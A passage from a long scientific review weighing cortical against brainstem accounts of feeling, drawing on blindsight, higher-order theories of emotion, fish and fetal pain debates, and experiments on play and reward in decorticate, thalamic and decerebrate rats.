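Defenders of the cortical view can accept most of the anatomy in these four theories. An animal has to rank its needs, and it may well do so in its midbrain, but they deny that it has to feel anything in the process. Their main evidence comes from vision research, where an experimenter can compare what a person's brain registers with what the person says they saw.

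### Responding to things one does not see

In a typical experiment, a researcher shows someone the same faint picture many times and asks each time whether they saw it. Because the picture never changes, any difference in brain activity between the seen and unseen trials should be related to seeing it.

Signals from the eye pass through structures beneath the cortex to the primary visual cortex, at the back of the head, and then spread quickly to other cortical areas. In the account Scientific American describes, this first sweep happens without awareness. People report seeing something only after the later areas send signals back and activity starts to circulate within the cortex.

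Some of the most direct support comes from recordings made with electrodes that surgeons implant in people with epilepsy to find where their seizures begin. The review *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* covers 37 articles based on such recordings. In one of them, Gaillard and colleagues (2009) showed words to ten patients and hid some of the words by flashing another image immediately afterwards. Electrodes at the back and sides of the brain picked up an early response to both hidden and visible words, but from about 200 milliseconds after the word appeared, they recorded a stronger response to the visible ones. Key (2014), in *Fish do not feel pain and its implications for understanding phenomenal consciousness*, reports that other researchers have disrupted the returning signals with magnetic pulses applied to the head, and that the pulses interfered with people's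 awareness of what was in front of them.

People with blindsight have lost part of the visual cortex and say they see nothing in the matching part of their visual field, yet they can respond to things there. LeDoux and Brown (2017), in *A higher-order theory of emotional consciousness*, cite studies in which threatening pictures shown in the blind area activated the amygdala, a cell group beneath the cortex that responds to danger. The patients also reacted physically, but they reported neither seeing the pictures nor feeling afraid. Similar cases exist for hearing and smell.

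Michel argues from these findings that if a person can respond to something without experiencing it, a response does not prove experience in a creature that cannot report it. He thinks unconscious processes drive most of what anyone does, so children with hydranencephaly may giggle and reach for toys because the unconscious part of their brain is still working. He is willing to attribute experience to mammals and birds, but not to fish or insects. He told Scientific American that even seeing a dim light "would require something like the cortex".

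Blindsight does not show that everything below the cortex is unconscious, because the patients keep nearly all of their cortex and some of the unconscious processing may happen there. Their abilities are limited, and experimenters usually have to urge them to guess, whereas the boy in the caregiver survey laughs for his mother without prompting. Damage to the visual cortex also disrupts the structures beneath it, as Sprague's cats showed when they began to turn towards objects again after a second injury, this time to the midbrain.

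The experiments on healthy vision have a different weakness. They depend on people reporting what they saw, and speaking, remembering and pressing buttons all use the cortex, so some of the late cortical activity may come from preparing the answer. Stockart and colleagues (2025) tried to separate seeing from reporting in 29 patients, according to *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*. The patients looked at faint faces and pressed a button at once, answered after a delay, or only watched while the faces varied in strength. The researchers trained a program on brain activity from the first task to tell seen faces from unseen ones, and it also worked on the second task in every region they examined. When the patients only watched, the program could distinguish stronger from weaker faces in the visual areas on the underside of the brain, but not in the parietal or frontal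 cortex. So the link between seeing and the visual cortex holds up when people don't have to report, while the role of the front of the brain is much less certain.

Researchers have also recorded from the thalamus in a few patients. Kronemer and colleagues (2022) found a response there about 250 milliseconds after a face appeared, but only when the patient saw it. Fang and colleagues (2025) found that the difference between seen and unseen patterns appeared earliest and most strongly in the middle of the thalamus, which then drove activity in the prefrontal cortex. Merker lists some of the same cell groups among those that Penfield and Jasper suggested for their centrencephalic system. These patients had to report what they saw, so the activity may reflect reporting rather than seeing, and the thalamus may only enable the cortex to produce the experience. Still, the difference between seeing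 and not seeing is not confined to the cortex.

Solms thinks vision is the wrong place to begin studying consciousness. Vision can occur unconsciously, so he considers it a poor guide to feelings, which by his definition are always conscious. Had researchers started with feeling, he told Scientific American, "there would have been no mystery to begin with". He is right that the results for vision do not automatically apply to feelings, because showing that sight needs feedback within the cortex does not show that hunger does. However, some psychologists think that even liking something can be unconscious.

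Michel has said he would reconsider, and would be "blown away", if a person who had lost the sensation of pain through cortical damage regained it while deep brain structures were being stimulated. Transcranial focused ultrasound, which sends sound waves through the skull, may let researchers stimulate those structures without surgery. In a paper with Daniel Freeman, a neurophysiologist who takes the opposite view of where consciousness lies, Michel has proposed using the technique. The return of pain might not persuade everyone, because the patient would still have a good deal of cortex, and defenders of the cortical view already attribute the fear or depression that deep electrodes can cause to activity higher up in the brain.

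### Feeling as an interpretation of one's own state

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux and the philosopher Richard Brown argue that the lesson from vision also holds for emotion. They think all conscious experience depends on one set of areas in the prefrontal, parietal and insular cortex, which they call the "general networks of cognition". These areas support attention, working memory (which holds information in mind for current use) and the monitoring of one's own thinking.

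In their account, the amygdala belongs to a "defensive survival circuit", which detects danger and triggers responses such as freezing and a racing heart. They offer four reasons to think that this circuit does not itself produce the feeling of fear. People's reports of how afraid they are correspond poorly to their bodily responses. Threatening pictures that people cannot consciously see still activate the amygdala, but the people report no fear, even when asked to examine their experience closely. The same is true of the blindsight patients. Damage to the amygdala reduces bodily responses to threat but leaves people able to feel afraid.

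So where does the fear come from? LeDoux and Brown explain it with the example of a snake at someone's feet:

1. The visual cortex represents the snake. Meanwhile the survival circuit produces the bodily reaction and releases chemicals that change processing across the brain.
2. Working memory combines the sight of the snake with stored facts about snakes and the harm they do. This is a higher-order representation, meaning a representation of something the brain has already represented. The person is not yet conscious of it.
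3. The cortical networks represent this combination again, and the person becomes conscious that there is something dangerous nearby.
4. If the combination also includes memories about the person's own self, the experience becomes one of danger to *her*.
5. Her racing heart and frozen posture match what she has learned about fear since childhood, which LeDoux and Brown call a fear schema. With the schema included, the experience is one of being afraid.

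Older higher-order theories posited only one extra representation, directed at a sensory state. LeDoux and Brown added another because of cases such as a rare form of Charles Bonnet syndrome, in which people with severe damage to the visual cortex have rich visual hallucinations. These people seem to have little or no sensory state to represent, so LeDoux and Brown locate the experience in the later representation.

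LeDoux and Brown write, "Without the self there is no fear or love or joy." An animal might be conscious of the facts of a situation, as in step 3, but without awareness of itself it would have no emotion. Joy would require memory, a concept of oneself and learned knowledge of what joy is like, so even a healthy newborn's joy would be in doubt. LeDoux and Brown work mainly with fear and accept that their conclusions may not fit every emotion equally well. The pleasure of a sweet taste is more like seeing red than like fear, and perhaps it needs only step 3. But that step still requires the cortical networks, which the laughing boy lacks. They also hold that much of working memory operates unconsciously, so on their account felt joy needs everything that some kinds of thinking need, and more.

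Some of LeDoux and Brown's evidence fits the subcortical view just as well. Merker and Panksepp emphasise the hypothalamus and the PAG, which patients with amygdala damage still have, so they too would expect fear to survive that damage. LeDoux and Brown have a better argument for doubting that electrical stimulation of the amygdala produces fear directly, which is that patients describe the experience vaguely and may be interpreting an unexplained bodily upset as fear.

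The reliance on verbal reports matters more here than it did for vision. According to *The hatching of consciousness*, LeDoux treats verbal report as the gold standard and accepts other signs only if researchers have checked them against it in humans. This rule is reasonable for experiments on adults who can talk, but researchers who apply it to creatures without a cortex can never find that one feels anything, even if it does, because none of them can report.

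Critics also object that higher-order theories would implausibly deny experience to many animals, perhaps all, as *Towards a comparative science of emotion* notes. The same survey describes a continuing dispute about whether prefrontal activity reliably accompanies awareness, and the results from patients who did not have to report add to the doubt. The review essay *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human*, which discusses LeDoux's book of the same name, raises the more basic objection that if consciousness is only the re-representing of mental contents, it is unclear why it is anything more than another kind of thinking. Solms's appeal to weights on errors faces the same problem.

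LeDoux and Brown agree with Solms that an emotion can never be unconscious, but they draw the opposite conclusion because they do not count the state that drives a rat to flee as an emotion. Solms's definition gives them no reason to change their minds. The dispute is over whether an animal can feel a state when nothing in its brain represents it as being in that state. LeDoux and Brown find it hard to imagine an experience that one is not aware of having, whereas Merker counts even the lowest step on his scale as conscious.

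The cortical view also has a milder version. *Piecing together the puzzle of emotional consciousness*, a 2023 review, groups LeDoux's theory with others in which subcortical circuits cannot by themselves cause an emotional experience "as humans conceive it". Someone could accept that wording and still think that a decorticate rat has some cruder feeling.

### The body's condition in the insula

We can learn little from vision about feelings such as warmth, itch or hunger. The neuroanatomist A. D. Craig gave a cortical account of these feelings in his 2009 review *How do you feel—now?* Fine nerve fibres carry information about temperature, pain, itch and the state of the organs up the spinal cord and through the brainstem to the thalamus. From there it reaches the back of the insula, the fold of cortex that Singer and Damasio also discuss. Craig argued that the insula then represents this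 information repeatedly, from back to front. The back holds something like a plain map of the body's condition. Further forward, the insula adds information about the surroundings and what the person wants. At the front, it combines everything into a single picture of the person's state at that moment, which Craig took to be the basis of the feeling self.

Craig thought the front of the insula mattered for feeling because of what he found in one of his brain-imaging experiments. Activity at the front of the right insula followed how cool a person said an object on their skin felt, while activity further back followed how cool it really was. He also suggested that the left forebrain has more to do with positive feelings and the right with negative ones, so a pleasantly warm bath would be felt through the left insula in particular.

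Craig and Damasio describe much the same route from the body to the brain. Damasio places the roots of feeling near the start of this route, in the medulla, and Craig places them near the end, in the insula. The temperature experiment does not show which of them is right, because activity in a region that prepares a person's judgement about a sensation would also match what the person reports. Patients who have lost the insula provide a better test, and some of them still report feelings.

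Craig thought that the direct route to the insula was well developed only in primates. If so, his theory suggests that rats and cats lack feelings like ours, even with an intact cortex. That makes it awkward support for Michel, who accepts that other mammals are conscious.

### Reading feeling from structure

In *Why fish do not feel pain* (2016), Brian Key, a neurobiologist at the University of Queensland, starts from the principle that structure determines function. Vertebrates use similar structures for similar jobs. For example, they all smell with the same kind of cell cluster at the front of the brain and walk or swim with rhythm-producing circuits in the spinal cord. Key therefore identified the part of the human brain that he thinks produces felt pain, listed its main features and looked for them in other animals. The list in his 2014 article applies to all felt states, including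 pleasure.

| Feature | What Key thinks it contributes |
|---|---|
| Separate areas for different kinds of information | Specialised processing, with several areas active at once |
| Maps of the body surface and the visual field | Fine distinctions between places and kinds of stimulus |
| Layers of cells | An orderly place for each set of incoming fibres |
| Columns, made up of minicolumns of 80 to 100 cells | A signal that stands out from background noise |
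| Strong two-way connections, near and far | A single experience instead of scattered features |

The fish pallium has no layers, and information from the eyes is spread diffusely across it. Birds also lack a layered cortex, but Key thinks that regions of their pallium act like layers and have the other features, so birds may be able to feel pain. Several critics nevertheless took Key to be saying that only an animal with a human cortex can feel pain. Key (2016) replied in *Going beyond just-so stories* that his features are necessary but not sufficient, and that a brain can have them without a cortex.

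Much of his case is that the behaviour people take for pain can occur without pain. People whose spinal cord has been completely severed pull back a leg they cannot feel. Goldfish that have lost the forebrain still escape from electric shocks, and some forebrainless fish still learn to avoid them, though more slowly. Fish that have lost their tail fin show no sign of protecting the injury and keep swimming against a current.

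Key's most direct evidence about the brainstem comes from rats. Researchers injected an irritant into the paws of decerebrate rats, which shook and licked the paw much as intact rats do. Morphine reduced this behaviour in the intact rats but not in the decerebrate ones. Key concludes that morphine works by changing an experience in the forebrain, and that rats therefore do not feel pain in the brainstem. But decerebration cuts off much more than the cortex, so the experiment cannot show which of the disconnected parts matters. Morphine placed directly in certain parts of the cortex also reduces the behaviour, but this may be because the cortex sends signals down to the brainstem. Merker, too, would expect a decerebrate rat to feel little.

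Key's reasons for excluding the midbrain are weak in a different way. He accepts that some fish have layers, column-like modules and separate sensory areas in the midbrain and hindbrain, but he rules these regions out because they lack the connections that would bind information together. He adds that the tectum, the fish counterpart of the superior colliculus, cannot be needed for responding to touch, because fish without one still startle. But by his own rule, responding to touch is no evidence of feeling it, so the startle response gives no reason to think that the tectum plays no part in feeling.

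Another problem with Key's list is that he took the features from humans, all of whom have a cortex and can say when they hurt. This method will pick up whatever the human cortex happens to have, whether or not pain needs it. More than forty commentaries and replies followed the 2016 article. Helmut Segner's has the pointed title *Why babies do not feel pain*. In another, Merker accuses Key of a "premature commitment to an exclusively corticocentric view". Key makes a stronger point when he asks his critics to be specific. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng had compared the cortex and the brainstem to jet engines and propellers, which both make aircraft fly. Key answered that anyone who says this should be able to point to the propeller and explain how it works.

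Merker and Solms have tried to explain how the midbrain could produce experience, but Key (2016) says in *Phenomenal consciousness in insects?* that no plausible theory places experience there, which dismisses their proposals without examining them. He also suggests two tests that do not depend on anatomy. One is whether a nervous system can represent its own sensory processing, which is close to LeDoux and Brown's requirement. The other is whether it can condense detailed information into a summary for working memory.

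Most of the features on Key's list help an animal tell sensations apart. He argues that without them a fish could not have distinct feelings of pinprick, heat, cold and cutting. He may well be right, but an animal does not have to tell heat from a pinprick to feel bad, or sugar from warmth to feel good. His argument is therefore stronger as an account of detailed sensation than as a case against simple pleasure.

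### Positions in between

Francisco Aboitiz and colleagues, who doubted that the colliculus registers what an object is, took a position between Merker and his opponents. In their view, the midbrain can support a brief form of consciousness before attention has selected anything, but the forebrain is needed to sustain it. A decorticate animal would then have moments of experience but could not hold on to them or connect them. On pleasure, this view is closer to Merker's, because a momentary pleasure is still felt. The boy might feel joy while he laughs and retain none of it afterwards. It is hard to see how anyone could check this, since reporting an experience depends partly on holding on to it.

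Stuart Derbyshire, a psychologist who studies pain, softened his view that pain depends on the cortex. In 2006 he wrote that fetuses cannot experience pain, according to The Christian Institute's *Unborn babies may feel pain from 12 weeks, says pro-abortion researcher*. *Fish lack the brains and the psychology for pain* (Derbyshire, 2016) supported Key but allowed that circuits below the cortex might produce an "immediate, raw" experience. The cortex seemed clearly necessary to him only for pain that one explicitly knows one is having.

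In 2020 he and John Bockmann, who disagrees with him about abortion, applied this distinction to the fetus in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. They did not claim to know that a fetus feels anything, but they conceded that neuroscience cannot rule out pain before 24 weeks of pregnancy, and they no longer considered it impossible from about 12 weeks. They meant pain that "just is", without any understanding of what it is or whose it is. They still thought that pain as adults know it, with its memories and fears, probably depends on widespread activity in the cortex.

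Derbyshire and Bockmann gave two quite different reasons. One was that scientists may have overstated the need for the cortex. A patient with extensive damage to the areas usually associated with pain still felt it, and people born unable to feel pain showed activity in the same areas when researchers applied a harmful stimulus. Derbyshire and Bockmann called these findings suggestive but not definitive. They also judged Merker's brainstem proposal at least as valid as the cortical one, because neither explains how nerve impulses become an experience.

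The other reason concerns the subplate, a temporary layer of cells that forms beneath the developing cortex. Fibres from the thalamus reach it at about 12 weeks, long before they connect to the cortex itself. In young ferrets, sounds produce a spatial pattern of activity in the subplate similar to the one later seen in the auditory cortex. Derbyshire and Bockmann think that the subplate might do early on what the cortex does later. Accepting this would probably require little change to the cortical view, because the subplate is an early part of the same system.

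The Christian Institute, a campaign group, reported that Derbyshire and Bockmann had found "good evidence" of pain in the fetus. In their article, that phrase refers to evidence that the nerve connections work. They did agree that doctors and pregnant women could reasonably consider pain relief for the fetus in later abortions. One would leave the decision to the people involved, while the other thinks pain relief should be standard after the first trimester. In his later slides, *What we can say about fetal pain*, Derbyshire says that current knowledge gives no reason to change how doctors carry out abortions or fetal surgery.

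Their date for possible pain is considerably earlier than the third trimester suggested by Sal-Sarria, Solms and Turnbull, who place feeling in the brainstem. The earlier date rests mainly on the subplate, but that argument doesn't apply to hydranencephaly, in which most of the tissue that would have formed the cortex is gone. Only their doubts about whether the cortex is necessary apply to the laughing boy.

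## What survives in animals when the cortex is removed

In animal experiments, researchers can choose how much of the brain to remove, which is impossible in children with hydranencephaly, and can check after the animal's death what the operation spared. The experiments show which behaviours someone who believes feeling requires a cortex has to explain without appealing to feeling, and how much of the brain each behaviour needs.

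### From raging cats to ordinary-looking rats

The early experiments are best known for the anger the animals showed. In 1892 the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz described a dog that had lived for eighteen months after he removed most of its cerebral hemispheres. It walked, slept and woke, and it growled and snapped when people handled it. The American physiologist Philip Bard showed in 1928 that cats without a cortex also become enraged. White notes that they react violently to mild disturbances that an ordinary cat would barely notice.

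Physiologists called this "sham rage", though nobody had shown that the cats felt nothing. Walter Hess, a Nobel laureate, produced similar attacks by stimulating the hypothalamus of cats, and he used the same phrase. According to Panksepp (2011), in *Cross-Species Affective Neuroscience Decoding of the Primal Affective Experiences of Humans*, Hess explained late in life that he had not wanted the behaviourists, who kept feelings out of science, to marginalise his work.

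Later experimenters removed the cortex from kittens and let them grow up. Merker cites a 1976 study by Bjursten and colleagues in which such cats moved about purposefully, oriented themselves by sight and touch, and learned to use visual cues to choose the correct arm of a T-shaped maze. They could also mate and care for their young.

The best evidence comes from rats, and Merker relies mainly on a 1990 study by the neuroscientist Ian Whishaw. Once decorticate rats have recovered from surgery, they look normal to a casual visitor in an ordinary laboratory, although an experienced observer can pick them out by their posture, movements and appearance. They stand, rear, climb, hang from bars, swim, eat, groom and defend themselves, and they sleep in normal postures. They keep only some of their skilled movements.

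Two of the surviving behaviours, mating and maternal care, normally go with strong feelings. Decorticate rats of either sex can mate successfully with a normal partner, though they leave out some parts of the usual sequence and perform others abnormally. Females that lost their cortex as newborns care for their pups less well than other mothers do, but well enough to raise them to maturity. In Panksepp's terms, LUST and CARE both survive in a damaged form. His 2011 article goes further, claiming that all the basic emotional urges "remain intact" after early removal of the cortex, which may be true even though the behaviour is impaired.

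The review *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* reports that decorticate rats keep their daily rhythms of sleep and activity but often do things at the wrong time or in the wrong place. It also says that the cortex is necessary for learning about places and contexts, while the subcortex can handle simple links between a cue and a response. White, however, cites complex spatial behaviour in decorticate rats as evidence of abilities they keep. Both claims can be true if the rats can find their way around but are worse at learning new layouts. Decorticate rats do as well as intact ones on a number of other learning tests, and White lists experiments in which rabbits and dogs without a cortex learned to associate one event with another.

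### Play without a cortex

Play is the most useful of these behaviours for studying pleasure because it gives a young rat no immediate benefit. Hunger and sexual drive can explain eating and mating, but rats seem to play because they like it.

A bout usually starts when one rat pounces, touching the other's neck with its snout. The other rat often rolls onto its back, and the first stands over it. Researchers call this position a pin and count pins to measure play. The rat underneath rolled over by its own movement and keeps trying to reach the other's neck, so a pin is not a defeat. The two also keep changing places, which does not happen in a serious fight.

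*The neurobiology of social play and its rewarding value in rats* (Vanderschuren, Achterberg and Trezza, 2016) describes experiments showing that rats value play. A rat has a playful partner in one chamber, and in another it is either alone or with a partner that a drug has made unplayful. Later, when the rat can move freely between the chambers with no partner in either, it spends more time in the one where it played. In one such experiment on ten rats, those that had pounced and pinned more developed a stronger preference for the play chamber. The preference was not related to how much they had sniffed or otherwise investigated their partner. These rats all had a cortex, so the experiments don't show how much, if at all, decorticate rats value play.

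The main study of decorticate play is Panksepp, Normansell and colleagues (1994), *Effects of neonatal decortication on the social play of juvenile rats*. Pairs of decorticate rats pinned each other about half as often as intact pairs did, and each pin was shorter. But their play looked essentially normal, and it was as vigorous as that of intact rats when measured by an electronic platform that recorded movement. Decorticates also solicited play as much as intact rats did. When a decorticate rat played with an intact one, the difference in pinning disappeared.

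Loss of touch probably explains some of the missing pins. Rats that had lost only the parietal cortex, which handles touch among other things, pinned 65 percent less than intact rats, a larger drop than in rats with no cortex, though they touched each other's backs about as often as before. When the researchers numbed the skin at the front of the back with a local anaesthetic, intact rats pinned less and the rats without parietal cortex stopped pinning altogether. A rat that barely feels the snout on its neck has less reason to roll over. Panksepp and colleagues concluded that changes in touch and movement might account for the lower counts, and that the motivation to play was essentially intact.

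Pellis, Pellis and Whishaw (1992), in *The role of the cortex in play fighting by rats*, had already found another reason for the drop. Their decorticate rats attacked as often as intact ones and were just as likely to defend themselves. Juveniles normally defend themselves by rolling right over, which produces a pin, while adults more often use other defences. The decorticate juveniles defended themselves like adults, and the difference between the groups shrank as the intact rats grew up and began to do the same. Pellis and colleagues suggested that the cortex holds back these rougher defences in young rats, so that they stay in close contact for longer and learn more from it.

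Later work from the same group described three abnormalities in decorticate play. In Forgie, Pellis and colleagues (2009), in *The role of the medial prefrontal cortex in the play fighting*, they are these:

- The rats do not change how they defend themselves as they grow up.
- They do not adjust their defence to the partner they are playing with.
- They rely on simpler defensive tactics overall.

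Different parts of the cortex seem to control different aspects of play fighting. *The modulation of play fighting in rats* reports that rats that lost the motor cortex ten days after birth no longer changed their defence with age but still treated different partners differently. Rats that lost it as adults also kept adjusting to a partner's social status. Damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, impairs the adjustment to partners, and damage to the medial prefrontal cortex makes rats shift to simpler tactics.

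None of these abnormalities suggests that the rats have lost interest in playing. But their failure to adjust to different partners is relevant to the laughing boy, whose grandmother reports that he reacts differently to her and to his mother. If a rat needs its cortex to treat playmates differently, the rat experiments give no reason to expect the boy's selectivity. The comparison is loose, because a rat might recognise a partner and still fail to change its tactics.

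In a comment printed with Merker's article, Panksepp described a class exercise that showed how normal decorticate rats can look. He gave each of sixteen undergraduates two adult rats, one intact and one that had lost its cortex at three days old. The students observed the rats freely for two hours and then had to say which was which. Twelve took the decorticate rat for the normal one. Panksepp explained that the decorticate rats were more active and seemed more engaged with their surroundings, while the intact rats were timid. In his view, removing the cortex had released the animals' emotions.

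Panksepp called the result a "statistically significant mistake", but this overstates the evidence. If all sixteen students had been guessing, twelve or more would have been wrong about 4 percent of the time. But nobody had reason to predict that they would do worse than chance, so equally lopsided results in the other direction should count too. That raises the figure to nearly 8 percent, above the usual 5 percent threshold. White's retelling also changes the details, giving thirty minutes of observation instead of two hours and describing the observers as graduate students. It remains striking that sixteen people with two hours to look could not reliably identify the rat without a cortex. However, they were beginners who probably expected brain damage to make an animal sluggish, whereas Whishaw's experienced observers would have known what to look for. Greater activity also does not necessarily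 mean that an animal feels more.

### Where play comes from instead

If play survives the loss of the cortex, some structure below it must produce play. Gloveli, Simonnet and colleagues (2023), in *Play and tickling responses map to the lateral columns of the rat*, looked for the source of play in the periaqueductal gray. Their young rats had an intact cortex and liked to play with people. An experimenter tickled each rat on the back or belly, and in another game the rat chased the experimenter's hand. The researchers used calls at about 50 kilohertz, which Panksepp interpreted as laughter, as a sign of the rats' mood.

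Researchers first injected muscimol, a drug that silences nerve cells, into the periaqueductal gray of four rats. The rats called much less when tickled on the back and were less willing to chase the hand. Tickling the belly, a stronger stimulus, still produced some calls, so the drug had not made them mute. Lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, had similar effects in six rats but also disturbed their movements.

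The researchers then recorded from 85 cells in the PAG of five rats. Being tickled involves strong touch and little movement, while chasing a hand involves running and almost no touch, so a cell that becomes active in both is more likely to be related to playfulness than to a particular sensation or action. Sixteen cells responded strongly to both, and they were concentrated in the lateral columns, strips of tissue along the sides of the PAG. Rats don't play when they are frightened, and when the researchers tickled them on a raised platform under bright light, the rats called much less and these cells fired less. The cells also fired just before and during calls, but most stayed active during tickling even when the researchers excluded the moments around each call.

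Finally, the team made cells in the lateral columns sensitive to light, so that light from an implanted fibre would switch them off. With the light on, the rats called less when tickled and spent less time playing with other rats. Each comparison used only three or four rats. For play between rats, the overall statistical test fell just short of the usual threshold for significance, although the comparison for the period when the light was on passed it.

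Gloveli and colleagues point out that blocking the PAG disrupted play far more than removing large areas of cortex did in the earlier studies. This is probably the best reason to think that the subcortex generates play and the cortex refines it. They name the hypothalamus, the amygdala and parts of the cortex among the PAG's likely partners in this. But the result shows only that play needs the PAG. As with the blank stare that PAG damage can cause, the rats may have lost the means of playing but kept the wish to play. The calls are also an imperfect guide. Vanderschuren and colleagues note that their relation to play is less simple than researchers first thought.

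### Losing the basal ganglia as well

Decorticate rats keep their basal ganglia, which may account for much of their surviving behavior. Thalamic rats have lost the basal ganglia as well as the cortex, but Merker's theory still predicts that they are conscious, because they keep the upper brainstem.

Joseph Huston and Alexander Borbély studied rats without a forebrain in the early 1970s. *The thalamic rat* (1974) reports that these rats were capable of operant learning, which means learning to repeat an action because of what follows it. They learned to make a movement that was followed by a weak electric current in the hypothalamus, which intact rats will work hard to get. With ordinary rewards, a badly damaged animal may fail to learn only because it cannot find or chew its food. Sending the current straight to the hypothalamus avoids this problem.

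The method also limits what the result can show. Hypothalamic stimulation tends to make an animal more active in general, so an increase in a movement counts as learning only if it happens because the movement brings the current. A rat that works for this current might also find no reward in food or a companion, because the current bypasses the early part of the route that a normal pleasure would take.

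*Hypothalamic self-stimulation in rats with one hemisphere isolated anterior to the midbrain* (1983) helped to trace the rest of that route. Researchers removed the cortex and basal ganglia on one side of the brain. On the other side, they left them in place but cut across the brain just in front of the superior colliculus, so that half of the forebrain had no direct connection to the brainstem below. Rats with both injuries still stimulated themselves through electrodes on either side of the hypothalamus.

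On the side with no hemisphere, the current could act through the hypothalamus's connections to the brainstem. On the other side, it could influence the animal's movements only by crossing to the opposite half of the brain and going down from there. The researchers traced nerve fibres that could provide this route, some of which cross between the two halves of the thalamus. So the reward doesn't depend on the hemisphere above the electrode or on the direct path down from it. But each rat still had the cortex of one hemisphere, and the current may have reached it from either electrode through the same crossing fibres. The thalamic rats, which had lost both hemispheres, are better evidence on whether reward needs any cortex.

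*Neurological tests and behavioral deficits in chronic thalamic and chronic decerebrate rats* (Grill and Norgren, 1978) compared ten thalamic rats with ten decerebrate and twelve intact rats. The thalamic rats were hard to tell from intact rats in how they climbed their cages, swept their whiskers back and forth and examined objects with their snouts. They also groomed themselves without prompting, but they aimed the movements badly and didn't get clean.

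An intact rat makes one set of mouth movements for tastes it accepts, such as sugar, and another for tastes it rejects, such as bitter quinine. The oddest result was that thalamic rats showed only the rejection movements, even though decerebrate rats, which have less working brain, reacted much like intact ones.

This difference does not fit a simple scale on which each additional part of the brain brings an animal closer to pleasure. The basal ganglia contain small "hedonic hotspots" that amplify accepting reactions, but losing them does not explain the difference, because a decerebrate rat's brainstem has lost contact with them too. More likely, some part of the thalamic rat's remaining forebrain, released from its usual control, suppresses the accepting movements. Sprague's cats stopped seeing in half of their visual field for a similar reason.

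The result also shows that two kinds of behaviour people take as signs of pleasure can occur separately. Thalamic rats will work for a rewarding current but do not make the facial expressions that go with a pleasant taste, while decerebrate rats make those expressions but do almost nothing spontaneously. Anyone who infers felt pleasure from behaviour therefore has to explain which sign counts, and why.

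### The brainstem on its own

Decerebrate rats do not go looking for food, so researchers have to put food in their mouths to test what they like. Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren had designed a test that does this and records the movements of the face and mouth. Grill (2014) recalls in *Ingestive Classics* that they wanted to understand why various treatments made rodents eat less, when some of the animals never approached the food.

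Grill and Norgren (1978), in *Chronically decerebrate rats demonstrate satiation but not bait shyness*, found that a decerebrate rat's reactions could change with its condition to some extent. When the rats were hungry, they swallowed a solution that they had rejected when full, just as intact rats did. The isolated brainstem evidently receives information about hunger that affects what the rat will accept, so swallowing is more than a fixed reflex to sweetness.

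The rats could not learn to avoid a taste paired with illness. The researchers repeatedly gave them a new taste and then lithium chloride, which made them sick. Intact rats come to reject a taste after this, which trappers call bait shyness, but the decerebrate rats kept accepting it.

Decerebrate rats can compare rewards over a short period. *Reward comparison in chronic decerebrate rats* (1997) tested rats with a weak and a strong sugar solution. Intact rats always licked more for the strong one, and the difference was larger when they received both on the same day. Decerebrate rats also licked more for the strong one, but only if the two alternated within a single session. Any memory they kept of the weaker solution did not last until the next day. The paper calls this the first evidence that the lower brainstem, cut off from the rest of the brain, can support behaviour that depends on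 short-term memory.

Grill and Norgren compared decerebrate rats with thalamic rats. The decerebrate rats ate food placed in their mouths and groomed well enough to keep their fur in good condition, but otherwise stayed still unless disturbed. A tail pinch, handling or a squirt of water could make them run, jump and climb with good coordination, a reaction that seemed out of proportion to the cause. They were also easier to provoke into attacking than the thalamic rats.

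Tony Prescott and Mark Humphries, who build models of how brains choose actions, suggested in a comment on Merker's article how a brain this reduced might stay coordinated. They pointed to the core of the reticular formation, a hindbrain network whose cells form a row of clusters like a "stack of poker chips". Each cluster may represent one part of an action, and the network would produce a complete action by switching on clusters that fit together and holding back those that do not. They showed in a computer simulation that this could work. Their model does not need a simulated body in a simulated world, which Merker's theory of consciousness requires. Coordinated movement is therefore weak evidence of feeling, especially in a decerebrate rat.

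Of the four brainstem theories, Damasio's gets the most support from these rats, because their brainstem responds to a taste differently depending on hunger, which is close to what he means by a feeling of the body's condition. A defender of the cortical view can argue, as Key does about pain, that the movements that go with pleasure do not require pleasure, since a rat with so little working brain still makes them.

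### How far the behaviour can be trusted

In most of these experiments, the rats and cats lost their cortex very early. The rats in Panksepp's classroom were three days old. A brain injured this early can reorganise itself as it grows, and the remaining parts may take on work they would not normally do. John Schlag, another commentator on Merker, raised this possibility for children. The superior colliculus still works in people with blindsight, so it does not seem to give a normal adult conscious sight, but Schlag wondered whether it might regain an older role in a child who never had a cortex. If so, animals that lose their cortex at birth are a good model of hydranencephaly but a poor guide to what the subcortex does in a healthy adult. Merker replies in effect that the broad range of behaviour also survives when the surgery is done in adulthood, at least in rodents. This is true, but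 the detailed studies of play used newborns.

The word "decorticate" can also overstate how much cortex was removed. Panksepp wrote of "neo-decortication", the removal of the neocortex, which is the six-layered sheet that makes up most of a mammal's cortex. The operation may leave older cortical tissue, such as the hippocampus and the areas that process smell, and some rats also keep a little neocortex. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* describes rats that still mated after losing "over 95%" of their neocortex. The remaining few percent is unlikely to run a rat's whole social life, especially if the surgery has cut its connections, but a defender of the cortical view needs to claim only that it might be enough for a faint experience.

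The basal ganglia matter more. Merker accepts Whishaw's conclusion that some of the surviving behaviour depends on them. Prescott and Humphries argue that the basal ganglia, rather than the colliculus, select what an animal does. The basal ganglia constantly inhibit the colliculus through the substantia nigra, and the colliculus can turn the animal towards something only when they lift that inhibition. On this account, they stop a rat from turning towards every loud or bright thing and let it respond to less conspicuous things that matter.

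The basal ganglia are also important for the enjoyment of play. Vanderschuren and colleagues identify one part of them, the nucleus accumbens, as a key site where the brain's opioids and dopamine influence it. Decorticate rats keep this structure, so their play supports the claim that an animal can play without a cortex, but does not show that the brainstem can produce play by itself. Evidence for that would have to come from thalamic rats that play. Experiments that do isolate the brainstem have shown rats working for electric current and licking their lips, but not playing with other rats.

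The learning that survives is weak evidence of feeling by itself, because people learn some things without being aware of them, as Solms points out in his argument for starting from affect. Learning to repeat an action for a reward is better evidence, because something in the animal has to register that the result was good. In a 2011 article, Panksepp argues that if an animal will work to get more stimulation of a circuit, the evidence that it has some positive experience is "close to definitive", unless somebody can show that rewards in people are typically unconscious. He regards the idea that a higher part of the brain turns the circuit's arousal into experience as "second best", because it adds a step that the evidence does not require.

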